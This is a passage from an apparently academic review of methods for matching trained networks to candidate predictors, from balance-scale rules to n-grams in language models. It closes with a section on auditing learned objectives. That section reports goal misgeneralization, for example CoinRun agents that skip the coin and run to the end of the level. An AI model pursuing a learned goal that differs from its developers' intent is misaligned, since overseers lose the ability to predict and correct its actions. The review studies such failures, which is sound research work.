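Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, objected that Siegler's method assigns children to rules by an arbitrary criterion. Latent class analysis instead estimates the groups from the answers. It assumes that each person belongs to one of a few hidden classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer to each problem. The probability of a full set of answers is then

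P(answers) = Σ_c π_c Π_i p_ci(answer to problem i),

where π_c is the share of people in class c, and p_ci gives that class's answer probabilities for problem i. The researcher fits these numbers with two classes, three classes and so on, tests how many classes the data need, and then interprets each class. A class that got the first three problems in the table right and answered "left" to the fourth would point to adding, even if nobody had proposed that rule.

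Jansen and van der Maas analyzed the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found latent classes that corresponded to rules, but some of the rules differed from Siegler's, and no class matched the correct rule. The rules of the transitional period were hard to identify. They also analyzed simulated answers from McClelland's network, but no latent class model fit them. They concluded that rules could not characterize the network's behavior, although the network had passed through the expected stages when McClelland classified its behavior using Siegler's list of rules.

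Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, extended the analysis to cascade-correlation networks. The networks learned some of the rules people use, but they also learned rules researchers had never seen before, and they did not appear able to master torque. Sorting the networks by human rules alone would have missed the new rules.

Shultz and Takane (2007), defending the networks in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, questioned whether the new rules were real. They argued that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret. They showed this in simulated networks and synthetic data, and recommended discounting such classes. They also conjectured that simple extensions would let the networks reach the torque rule, and complained that the search for rules distracts from behavior that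 rules do not explain.

In their reply, *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007) used new simulations to argue that the method's faults were less severe. They also pointed out that Siegler's scoring is much like a very restricted latent class analysis. In the formula, Siegler's method fixes the answer probabilities in advance at the values the four rules imply. Going back to a preset list would therefore keep the assumption of separate classes and rule out finding a new one.

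A method that can discover unlisted strategies can also produce spurious ones, so a new class needs further evidence. For networks, a researcher can get this evidence fairly easily by training more of them and checking whether the same class appears again.

### Strategies that change by degrees

Latent class analysis drops the list of rules but still assumes a small number of distinct strategies. Schapiro and McClelland questioned this assumption and showed that the results can change with the constraints a researcher imposes to limit the number of fitted values. In their view, children become gradually more sensitive to distance. A child with weak sensitivity would use distance only when the difference is large, which matches neither Rule I nor Rule II.

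They tested this view on data that Jansen and van der Maas had collected in 2001 from 314 children aged 6 to 10. In one test, both sides had equal weights, and the difference in distance rose and then fell over nine problems. Some children started answering correctly as the difference grew. Some of them kept answering correctly to the end, which is called a sudden jump. Others went back to answering "balance", but only at a smaller difference than the one at which they had switched to correct answers, a delay called hysteresis. Jansen and van der Maas took both patterns as signs of an abrupt change of rule. Switching at the same difference in both directions would suggest graded sensitivity to distance.

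McClelland's original network showed only this last pattern, because nothing in it could change during a test. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance after each answer. They tested each of 30 extended networks repeatedly during training.

| Pattern | Children | Original network | Extended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
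| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Same switching point both ways | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended networks produced the supposed signs of a rule change without containing any rules. However, the researchers tried several settings for noise and attention and kept those that fit best, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

The children also changed more abruptly than the networks. Before and after this test, each child took a short test on which a child using Rule I should score one and a child using Rule II should score four. Of the children who first scored one and then improved, 57 percent moved to a score of two or three, compared with 89 percent of the networks. Schapiro and McClelland acknowledge that a few children made larger changes than their model does, but they still consider a continuous transition typical.

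### A blurred memory of the training tasks

Researchers who track transformers have occasionally tested a candidate beyond the usual pair. One example is the smoothed dMMSE of Raventós and colleagues, which represents a network that has memorized its training tasks imprecisely. Its prior is

(1/D) Σ_i N(w_i, ε²I),

a mixture of normal distributions centered on the training vectors w_i. The width ε controls the blur. At zero, the estimator is dMMSE, and at very large values its prior is much broader than the distribution of the tasks.

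In the earlier one-weight example, the training slopes are 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context has a single example, x = 1, y = 0.5. Suppose ε is 0.5. If the true slope is near 1, the example moves the estimate from 1 to 0.75, and if it is near −1, the estimate moves to −0.25. These cases have posterior probabilities of 88 and 12 percent, so the smoothed estimate is 0.88 × 0.75 − 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.63. A blend of 41 percent dMMSE and 59 percent ridge regression gives the same estimate, so on this context a blurred memory of the training slopes could be mistaken for a partial transition between the two standard candidates.

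From 2¹³ training tasks upward, the transformer did better on new tasks than this estimator even at its best width, so no single width can explain the transformer's performance. The comparison does not rule out a memory that is sharp for some tasks and blurred for others, since the estimator uses the same width for all of them. With fewer tasks, the transformer did not beat the estimator at its best width, so some amount of blur could still account for the transformer's error there.

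The same researchers also tested whether transformers fall back on ridge regression whatever the tasks. They drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not the best estimator. With enough tasks, the transformers learned the best estimator for that distribution.

### Finding an axis without being given the candidates

Carroll and colleagues looked for the main differences among their regression networks without specifying any candidates. They gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all from one task that was in every run's training set. Each checkpoint made a prediction at 16 positions in each sequence, producing 8,192 numbers that can be treated as a point in 8,192-dimensional space. The 24 runs produced about 53,000 of these points.

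The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. They call the method joint trajectory analysis because they analyzed all the runs together. The first component mostly tracked how well a network had learned the shared task. The second corresponded to the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression. It depended most on the predictions for the third, fourth and fifth examples, early in the sequence, where the two estimators disagree most.

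The researchers found the components without using either estimator, and only then calculated where the two would lie. This is good evidence that the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression is a real feature of how these networks develop rather than an artifact of measuring it. But the runs differed only in their number of training tasks, which determines how far the two estimators differ, so the design made the axis between them more likely to be prominent.

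The two components explained only 27.5 percent of the variance. The rest may contain noise, fine details or a strategy that nobody has described, and we cannot tell which from the percentage alone. When the researchers examined two more components, the third depended strongly on the first two examples and the fourth mainly on later ones. The analysis would miss any strategy that differs from the others only on unfamiliar tasks, because all the sequences came from a familiar task.

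Principal components can also show meaningless turning points, because even a random walk produces smooth curves when plotted this way. Carroll and colleagues trusted the turn away from ridge regression because the loss on new tasks turned at the same time. The plot also looked rather different with evenly spaced checkpoints than with checkpoints concentrated early in training. The method supplies only directions, so researchers still have to recognize what a direction represents, which here meant comparing it with two known estimators.

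### Searching for programs and training tiny networks

Cognitive scientists have begun to automate the search for candidates, mostly for reward-learning tasks. In these tasks, a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options whose chances of reward differ and often change. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write short programs that predict the next choice. A search procedure scores each program on the recorded choices and gives the better ones back to the language model to improve. The resulting programs predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies better than the best models researchers had written by hand.

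Such a search produces an explicit rule, which can serve directly as a candidate predictor. But it can find the strategy only if a reasonably short program can express it and the language model can generate that program. The search also favors rules that predict the recorded choices, so if the data contain few contexts like the four blue balls, it will favor the add-half rule over a blend only slightly, if at all.

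In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead trained recurrent networks with one to four units to predict the choices of individual people and animals. Across six reward-learning tasks, these networks often predicted choices better than the standard cognitive models and about as well as much larger networks. Because the networks have so few units, a researcher can plot how each outcome changes a network's state and infer something like a rule from the plot.

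The number of units the tiny network needs is also evidence about the model's strategy. In the two-color urn task, M needs to remember only one number, the difference between the two counts, while G and the add-half rule need both counts. A model that requires two numbers is therefore unlikely to be following M, even if nobody knows what it is following. The approach assumes that the strategy needs little memory and that the tiny network produces the behavior in the same way as the model. Because different internal steps can produce the same outputs, the plots describe the tiny network and not necessarily the model it imitates. The researcher still has to interpret the plots.

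### Recovering a prior from generated sequences

If a network is approximately Bayesian, a researcher can try to infer its prior instead of guessing it. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, do this with predictive Monte Carlo. They study "Bayes-filtered" transformers, which are trained on sequences whose underlying task is drawn from a prior, as in the urn experiments. The network generates a long sequence by repeatedly sampling from its own forecasts. In the urn task, the share of each color in that sequence is approximately one draw from the network's implicit prior over urns, so the shares from many sequences approximate the whole prior. If the researcher starts each sequence with the same observed balls, the shares instead approximate the network's posterior given those balls.

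This would expose the add-half rule even if nobody had thought of it. Sequences generated by M would end up about 20 or 80 percent red. With G, every share of red would be equally likely, so about 20 percent of the sequences would be less than a tenth or more than nine tenths red. With the add-half rule, about 41 percent of the sequences would be that lopsided.

Aswadi and colleagues tested the technique on urns, linear regression and Markov chains. With four or eight training tasks, the recovered priors matched the lists of tasks the networks had trained on. The recovered posteriors also showed both the shift from M to G as D increased and transient generalization at intermediate D. In the urn task with contexts of 16 balls, the posteriors showed the shift, but an ordinary comparison of forecasts did not.

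The researchers argue that comparing forecasts is fragile because different beliefs can give the same forecast. For example, someone who knows that an urn is half red gives a 0.5 chance of drawing a red ball, and so does someone who thinks the urn is equally likely to be all red or all blue. Their forecasts differ once they see a ball, and predictive Monte Carlo works by tracking how forecasts change as more balls are drawn. Because it uses only the network's outputs, it is best seen as a way to choose informative contexts and combine the forecasts on them.

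For urns and regression, the technique assumes that the order of the items in a generated sequence does not matter, at least in the long run. A perfectly Bayesian network would meet this condition, but nobody can currently prove that a trained network does. Tests of a related condition on TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, have been inconclusive because they need so many samples. Falck and colleagues found that large language models violate a similar condition, which suggests that the technique may not transfer to them easily.

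The researcher must also decide in advance what form a task takes, such as a list of color probabilities or a vector of regression weights. The technique then returns a distribution over tasks of that form, even if the network represents its data differently. If a network trained on urns had learned to predict that each color tends to repeat, the color probabilities alone would not reveal it.

A mismatch can be hard to interpret. In one regression experiment, Aswadi and colleagues gave a network trained on eight tasks a context of eight examples from a new task, and the recovered posterior matched neither M's nor G's. The researchers do not know whether the network was using a strategy that no one has listed as a candidate or whether its generated sequences violated the technique's assumptions.

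## Candidate predictors for models trained on natural language

Researchers cannot compute the ideal predictor for natural text because nobody can write down the prior it needs. Counting which words follow each context in a large corpus does not solve the problem, because most long contexts occur there once or not at all. If a context occurs once, counting gives the word that followed it a probability of 1.

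Researchers therefore compare language models with simpler rules that use only part of the context. An n-gram model predicts from the last n − 1 words:

P(w | last n − 1 words) = (times w followed these words) / (times these words occurred).

If a corpus contains "chocolate" 1,000 times and "chocolate cake" 120 times, the bigram model (n = 2) gives "cake" a probability of 0.12 after "chocolate". The unigram model (n = 1) ignores the context and gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the corpus. An n-gram model takes its counts from the training corpus, whereas 1-Gen and 2-Gen in the Markov-chain task counted symbols in the current context.

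N-gram models of different lengths overlap. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which probes a language model for n-gram statistics at 19 checkpoints, uses the identity

log P(w | v) = log P(w) + PMI(w; v),

where PMI, the pointwise mutual information, is how much the log probability of w changes when the previous word is v. If "cake" makes up one word in 10,000, its log₂ probability is −13.3, and a preceding "chocolate" adds 10.2 bits to give −3.1. A language model that has learned only word frequencies will therefore already correlate with the bigram model.

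Researchers also use similarity in meaning as a predictor. They represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. They average the embeddings of the words in the context and measure how closely the next word's embedding points in the same direction as this average. The result is a score rather than a probability, so they have to fit how strongly a model's probabilities depend on it.

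### N-gram comparisons in 2024

An n-gram model can also generate test inputs. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on sequences of about 2,000 tokens. They generated the sequences from unigram and bigram models of Pythia's training corpus, so the sequences have the token or token-pair frequencies of real text but no other structure. A model that relies on those frequencies should predict the sequences well, and better than a model that relies on grammar.

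Pythia's loss on both kinds of sequence reached a low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. We would expect the rise if the models had moved on to longer patterns. The second fall seems to come from in-context learning. Early in training, the largest model's loss was about the same at every position in a sequence, but at later checkpoints it declined as the sequence went on. A low loss on bigram text can therefore come from stored pair frequencies early in training and from adapting to the sequence later. Averaging the loss over positions would hide this difference. Belrose and colleagues treat this evidence as correlational.

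*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) used a much larger set of rules. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule can require that token, skip it or accept any token in its place. In one children's story, the transformer predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to". A rule that matches a period, any one token and then "loved to" made the same prediction, although the story continued with "climb".

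For every context, Nguyen picked the rule whose prediction was closest to the transformer's. The chosen rule and the transformer agreed on the most likely token for 79 percent of tokens in simple children's stories and 68 percent in Wikipedia articles. These figures are higher because each rule was picked from hundreds using the transformer's own prediction. On the children's stories, a single rule that uses the longest matching context agreed only 57 percent of the time. Although each individual rule is a candidate predictor, "the closest rule" isn't one, because it has no output until the transformer has made its prediction. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description, not an explanation.

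The choice of rule was less arbitrary in contexts where five training runs gave similar predictions, because some n-gram rule usually came close to those predictions, even if the context was rare. During training, the transformer's predictions first moved toward the rules that use up to four tokens and later away from them, but kept getting closer to the rules that use six or seven.

### Three phases in language-model training

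In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested whether such changes occur in language models generally. They used ten sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2 and 18 small models they trained themselves. Six of the 18 were transformers, and the other 12 used Mamba or RWKV, two designs that carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They analyzed 1,418 models, counting each checkpoint separately.

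The test items were words from web sentences that did not appear in the training data. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. They then fitted

log P_model(word) ≈ a + b₁ · log(frequency) + b₂ · log(5-gram score) + b₃ · similarity

to about 78,000 words and checked the fit on another 39,000. They rescaled the variables so that the coefficients could be compared.

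If a five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, the 5-gram method drops the earliest word and multiplies the score by 0.4, repeating both steps until it finds a match. For example, if the first match is a three-word sequence with a count ratio of 0.3, the score is 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.048. The scores for all possible next words do not add up to one, so researchers cannot use them directly in a KL divergence.

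The influence of each heuristic changed in the same order in every kind of model.

| Phase | Word frequency | 5-gram score | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply to its peak | Dips slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Dips briefly in some cases |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off | Remains positive |

The three heuristics explained the most variance, between 86 and 98 percent depending on the model, when the influence of word frequency peaked. The share then fell sharply, but after the first few dozen steps (128 for the smallest model) it never went below 50 percent. In larger models, word frequency lost more of its influence and the 5-gram score gained more.

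The simple correlations, without the regression, followed a similar pattern. The models' log probabilities correlated most strongly with word frequency at first, then with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. From step 80 onward, any two of the 18 small models correlated at 0.93 or higher at the same step, even when only one was a transformer. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself produce the phases. Their evidence from non-transformers is limited to models with at most 169 million parameters, trained on about two billion tokens.

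The test covers a narrow part of language. The researchers left out sentences with capitalized words after the first, which removes most names. Each model received only the beginning of one sentence, which provides little context for in-context learning. The researchers also scored only the word that came next, so a heuristic could fit well while giving very different probabilities to the alternatives than the model did.

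Because Michaelov and colleagues fitted new coefficients at every checkpoint, their regression describes the phases but does not predict them. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measured how strongly three Pythia models preferred the correct answer to a factual prompt, and used unigram, bigram and trigram counts in the corpus to predict how this preference would change during training. For facts not used in the fit, the predictions explained about 78 percent of the variance. This is stronger evidence that n-gram statistics influence what these models learn and when, though the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

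### What a high share of explained variance can miss

A heuristic can explain most of the variance in a model's probabilities without explaining the ability a researcher cares about. Suppose a test contains 100 words. For 98 of them, the model's probability equals the word's frequency, and the log₂ frequencies of those 98 words have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 4. The other two words are possible endings of "Ann had six pears and ate one, so she has", and both have a log₂ frequency of −10.

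| Ending | Frequency rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| five | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0002% |
| four | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 50% |

Model A subtracts correctly and Model B gets the answer wrong. Each model differs from the frequency rule by 9 bits on each ending, so the unexplained sum of squares is 2 × 9² = 162. The 98 other words contribute 98 × 4² = 1,568. The frequency rule therefore explains 1,568/1,730, or 91 percent, of the variance in both models, even though it does not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. It would explain 100 percent of the variance in a third model that could not subtract and gave both endings their usual frequency.

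The shares that Michaelov and colleagues report are ambiguous in the same way. The explained share fell most in the largest Pythia models, which were already doing better than smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The researchers infer that the large models were probably using more complex cues. This is plausible, but the unexplained share could also reflect six-word sequences, similarities that the embeddings capture poorly, or noise, and its size is not enough to tell which.

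To test whether a model subtracts, a researcher needs diagnostic inputs on which the heuristics score the right and wrong answers equally, as with the two endings about pears. If the model consistently prefers the right answer on these inputs, the heuristics cannot explain the preference. Such inputs are rare in ordinary text, so they have little effect on an average over it.

A predictor that fits well is still useful for finding errors. Michaelov and colleagues found that models gave common words too much probability relative to the 5-gram score, and continued to do so late in training. They also cite studies in which larger models kept completing familiar phrases even when the context called for something else.

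### Wind tunnels with exact answers

Another approach gives up natural text and keeps the exact answers. In the Bayesian wind tunnels of Agarwal and colleagues, from December 2025, one task is the secret pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Another uses a hidden Markov model, which is like the urn task with someone secretly swapping the urns between draws. The ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state s (each urn) and updates it after every symbol o:

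new P(s) ∝ E(o | s) · Σ_r T(s | r) · old P(r),

where E(o | s) is the probability that state s produces the symbol and T(s | r) is the probability of moving from state r to state s.

Suppose balls are drawn from one of two urns, and the same urn stays in use from one draw to the next with probability 0.9. The first urn is 80 percent red and the second is 20 percent red. If both urns are equally likely at first, drawing a red ball raises the probability of the first urn to 0.8. The chance of a swap before the next draw lowers this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the probability that the next ball is red is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

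Agarwal and colleagues used five states and five symbols. They drew new values of E and T for every sequence, and the network read these values at the start. Even with coarse rounding, there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of values, so the network can't feasibly memorize them, just as in the pairing task.

The researchers compared the entropy (uncertainty in bits) of each forecast with that of the ideal forecast. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters was off by an average of 0.003 bits on the pairing task, and another of about the same size was off by 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov task. The second transformer's error grew to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long as those in training. Networks of similar size without attention or recurrence were off by 1.85 bits on the pairing task and 0.41 bits on the hidden Markov task.

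Two forecasts can have the same entropy and still differ, as forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 for red do. So the researchers also measured the KL divergence, which was only about 0.001 bits for new inputs in the pairing task and 0.0002 bits for the hidden Markov task. However, the precision depended on the set-up. A different transformer of nearly the same size, which they used to compare network designs, had an entropy error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, about 650 times that of the first transformer.

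In July 2026, Dalal and colleagues added uncertainty about the kind of rule. Each sequence pairs the numbers 0 to 15 with one another, and the pairing is equally likely to be arbitrary or mutual. In a mutual pairing, if 3 leads to 9, then 9 leads to 3. Suppose a sequence has shown that 3 leads to 9 and 5 leads to 12, and the network must now predict where 9 leads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pairing is mutual is 0.552. If it is mutual, the answer must be 3. If it is arbitrary, each of the 14 unused numbers is equally likely. The ideal predicted probability of 3 is therefore 0.552 + 0.448/14 = 0.584. If the answer is 3, the odds of a mutual pairing rise by a factor of 14 and its probability becomes 0.95.

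A transformer with 2.8 million parameters matched the ideal entropy to within about 0.01 bits. It did equally well when the researchers replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence.

Small changes to the task could make the match much worse. In one version, the alternative to an arbitrary pairing was adding a fixed number to each input, wrapping around after 15. The error was 0.12 bits with ordinary numbers but 1.28 bits with changing symbols, and a network 112 times as large hardly did better. When the rule was to multiply and then add, the error was 1.11 bits even with ordinary numbers. A near-perfect match on one artificial task is therefore weak evidence of a match on a similar task, and even weaker evidence of a match on natural text.

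### Commercial models on the same task

Dalal and colleagues also described the mutual-pairing task in words to five commercial language models. The second column of numbers gives the average error in the probability that each model implicitly assigned to a mutual pairing.

| Model | Entropy error (bits) | Error in probability of mutual pairing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
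| GPT-4o-mini | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Small transformer | 0.011 | 0.004 |

As the commercial models saw more pairs, they became more certain, and their implicit probabilities moved in the right direction. The reported calibration gap of about 55 times is GPT-4o's entropy error divided by the small transformer's. The researchers call GPT-4o the best of the five, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly lower entropy error. Claude's error of 0.50 in the other column means it hardly distinguished the two kinds of pairing, so a forecast can have nearly the right uncertainty for the wrong reasons. In that column, GPT-4o's error was 45 times the small transformer's.

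Part of the gap may come from the measurement. For the OpenAI models, the researchers spread the probability not assigned to the top five tokens evenly among the other tokens. For Claude and Gemini, they had to estimate the probabilities from 20 sampled answers. An even forecast over 14 numbers has an entropy of 3.81 bits, but estimating it from 20 samples would give about 3.26 bits on average. Sampling alone can therefore produce an error of about half a bit, as large as the error reported for Claude.

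The comparison also assumes a prior that the commercial models had no access to. The small transformer had learned from its training data that half of the pairings were mutual. The commercial models' prompt specified only that the function was a bijection (a one-to-one pairing). A perfectly Bayesian model that assigned mutual pairings a low prior probability would still have scored badly. The result therefore depends on how well a model updates its beliefs, how well its prior fits the task and how precisely the researchers could measure its forecasts. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the gap may be different for newer ones.

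The results also depended on how the researchers obtained an answer. When they asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, it was right 9 percent of the time, close to the 6 percent expected from guessing. Its immediate next-token probabilities gave the right answer 21 percent of the time. The researchers tried only one prompt for this, so the finding is tentative, but it means a candidate may match a model's next-token probabilities without matching the answers the model gives after reasoning.

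### What is lost with deployed models

Open language models such as Pythia lie between the artificial tasks and commercial models in what a researcher can check.

| | Artificial tasks | Open models such as Pythia | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Known tasks | Public corpus | Usually secret |
| Candidates | Exact formulas | N-grams and other heuristics | Heuristics from another corpus |
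| Checkpoints | As many as needed | A published series | Usually only the finished model |
| Outputs | All probabilities | All probabilities | A few probabilities or samples |

Without the training data, a researcher cannot tell whether an input is new to the model. Michaelov and colleagues had both of their training corpora, so they could remove every test sentence that occurred in either one. Lacking n-gram counts from the training data is less of a problem, because their results hardly changed when they took the counts from the corpus a model had not trained on. Their fit is therefore too coarse to show which of the two corpora a model learned from.

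A poor fit is harder to interpret without exact candidates. In the urn task, a poor fit to every blend of M and G is a sign that a candidate was omitted. Every heuristic for natural text leaves much of the model's behavior unexplained, so unexplained behavior alone does not identify a particular omitted candidate.

Without checkpoints, a researcher cannot see a transient phase such as the regression networks' temporary move toward ridge regression. This obstacle applies mainly to outsiders, because a company that keeps its checkpoints and training data could run the n-gram comparisons on its own models.

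After commercial models learn to predict text, developers train them further with examples of good answers and rewards for desired behavior. N-gram models are poor candidates for what this stage teaches, and researchers who study it compare a model's behavior with candidate goals instead.

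## Candidate goals and the auditing of learned objectives

A goal can serve as a candidate predictor of a model's behavior only when a researcher also assumes how competent the model is. Knowing that an agent wants a coin is not enough to predict its actions, because it may be too clumsy to reach the coin. If the researcher writes the goal as a reward for each outcome and specifies a level of competence, the two together give a probability for every choice. The goal that best accounts for a trained model's choices is its learned objective, which may differ from the goal its developers intended.

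A common formula for these probabilities is

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b)),

where s is the situation, a is one of the options, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after choosing a. The sum runs over all the options b. The number β is the level of competence. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably.

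*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If β is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the two options have weights of 2 and 0.5, so the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8. If β is 3, the probability is above 0.99.

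### Why choices do not determine a goal

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the mouse's choices unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because the two sets of rewards express the same goal in different units. Ambiguity matters more when different goals lead to the same choices in every situation a researcher has observed. If the cheese has always been on the left, "go to the cheese" and "go left" fit the mouse's choices equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) follows Amin and Singh in calling this experimental unidentifiability. A researcher can resolve it by putting the cheese on the right.

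No experiment of that kind can separate a goal from the assumption about competence. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese wherever the cheese is placed. It may want the cheese and choose well. It may want to avoid the cheese and always choose the worst option, which corresponds to a negative β. Or it may want nothing and have a fixed habit of moving toward cheese. All three explanations predict the same move in every situation, so more data cannot distinguish them.

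All three accounts here are about equally short, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that simplicity does not solve the problem in general. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the agent's competence before they can infer its goal, for example that it does better than chance at getting what it wants.

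### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiments on learned objectives use a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward only by collecting the single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they need.

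Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

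Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But during training, an agent that always ran right received as much reward as one that looked for the coin.

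Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. An agent that runs to the end of those levels usually loses reward, so the two goals no longer earn the same reward during training.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. In a maze, the goal's position had to vary more. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer worked every time.

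### The evidence from ten levels

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a set of test levels favors one goal over another. Suppose "seek the coin" predicts that the agent will collect a displaced coin with probability 0.95, and "go to the end" predicts 0.2 because the agent sometimes runs into the coin by accident. The agent collects the coin in three of ten test levels.

Each collected coin favors "seek the coin" by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75 to 1. Each missed coin favors "go to the end" by 0.8/0.05, or 16 to 1. Together they favor "go to the end" by

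16⁷ / 4.75³ ≈ 2.5 million to 1.

When the coin is at the end of the level, a competent agent with either goal will collect it, so each such level has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even a million of these training levels would not change the odds between the two goals.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often an agent collects the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by making the coin invisible and counting how often the agent would have hit it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an ordinary agent collected 59.13 percent of the displaced coins, only slightly above the baseline of 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that the difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. With an accident rate of 55.5 percent, collecting six coins in ten levels would favor "go to the end" by only about 250 to 1.

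The ratio also depends on how competent we assume the agent is. An agent that seeks the coin but succeeds only 30 percent of the time fits a result of three coins in ten slightly better than "go to the end" does, by about 1.3 to 1. The coin count alone therefore cannot rule out a clumsy seeker. The agent's behavior when it misses the coin is more informative. A clumsy seeker should die or get stuck on the way to the coin, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past it and finished the level.

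### More than one wrong goal

"Go to the end" could mean heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two goals by making the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The same agent was trained using two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest for positions just in front of the wall, and in a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. So the developers intended one goal, the critic's estimates fit a second, and the actor's moves fit a third. The agent's goal is not well defined until a researcher specifies which outputs it is supposed to explain.

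In another game, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color more than shape. The training reward never specified which feature mattered, so neither choice is clearly wrong.

In the other game, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest it opened. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. The researchers also plotted the agent's reward throughout training, and it was much lower on the levels with many keys than on the training levels. Someone who looked only at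 the training reward would therefore not have seen the problem.

*CoinRun* reports a possible remedy for agents that learn the wrong goal. Its method, ACE, let an agent continue learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it any information about rewards there, and the agent went for the coin. By contrast, the agents that Langosco and colleagues tested had seen no such levels before the test.

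### Scoring an agent against a hypothesized goal

Some behavior has no goal worth naming. Langosco and colleagues adopt a method from Orseau and colleagues (2018) that compares two broad explanations of an agent's path through a grid. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal. The other is that it is a "device", which applies a fixed rule to what is directly in front of it. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the goals or all the rules:

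P_agent(path) = Σ_R P(path | R) · P(R),
P_device(path) = Σ_d P(path | d) · P(d).

Here R is a reward and d is a rule. By their definition, an agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but its paths are more probable under the first formula. They tested the method on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It classified paths to the wrong square as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as paths to the right square. For paths that wandered at random before reaching a memorized route, the probability was about 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

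MacDermott and colleagues measure how well one particular goal predicts an agent's choices. Their score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares the goal's predictions with random guessing:

score = max_β E[ log P_β(choice | situation) − log(1/n) ],

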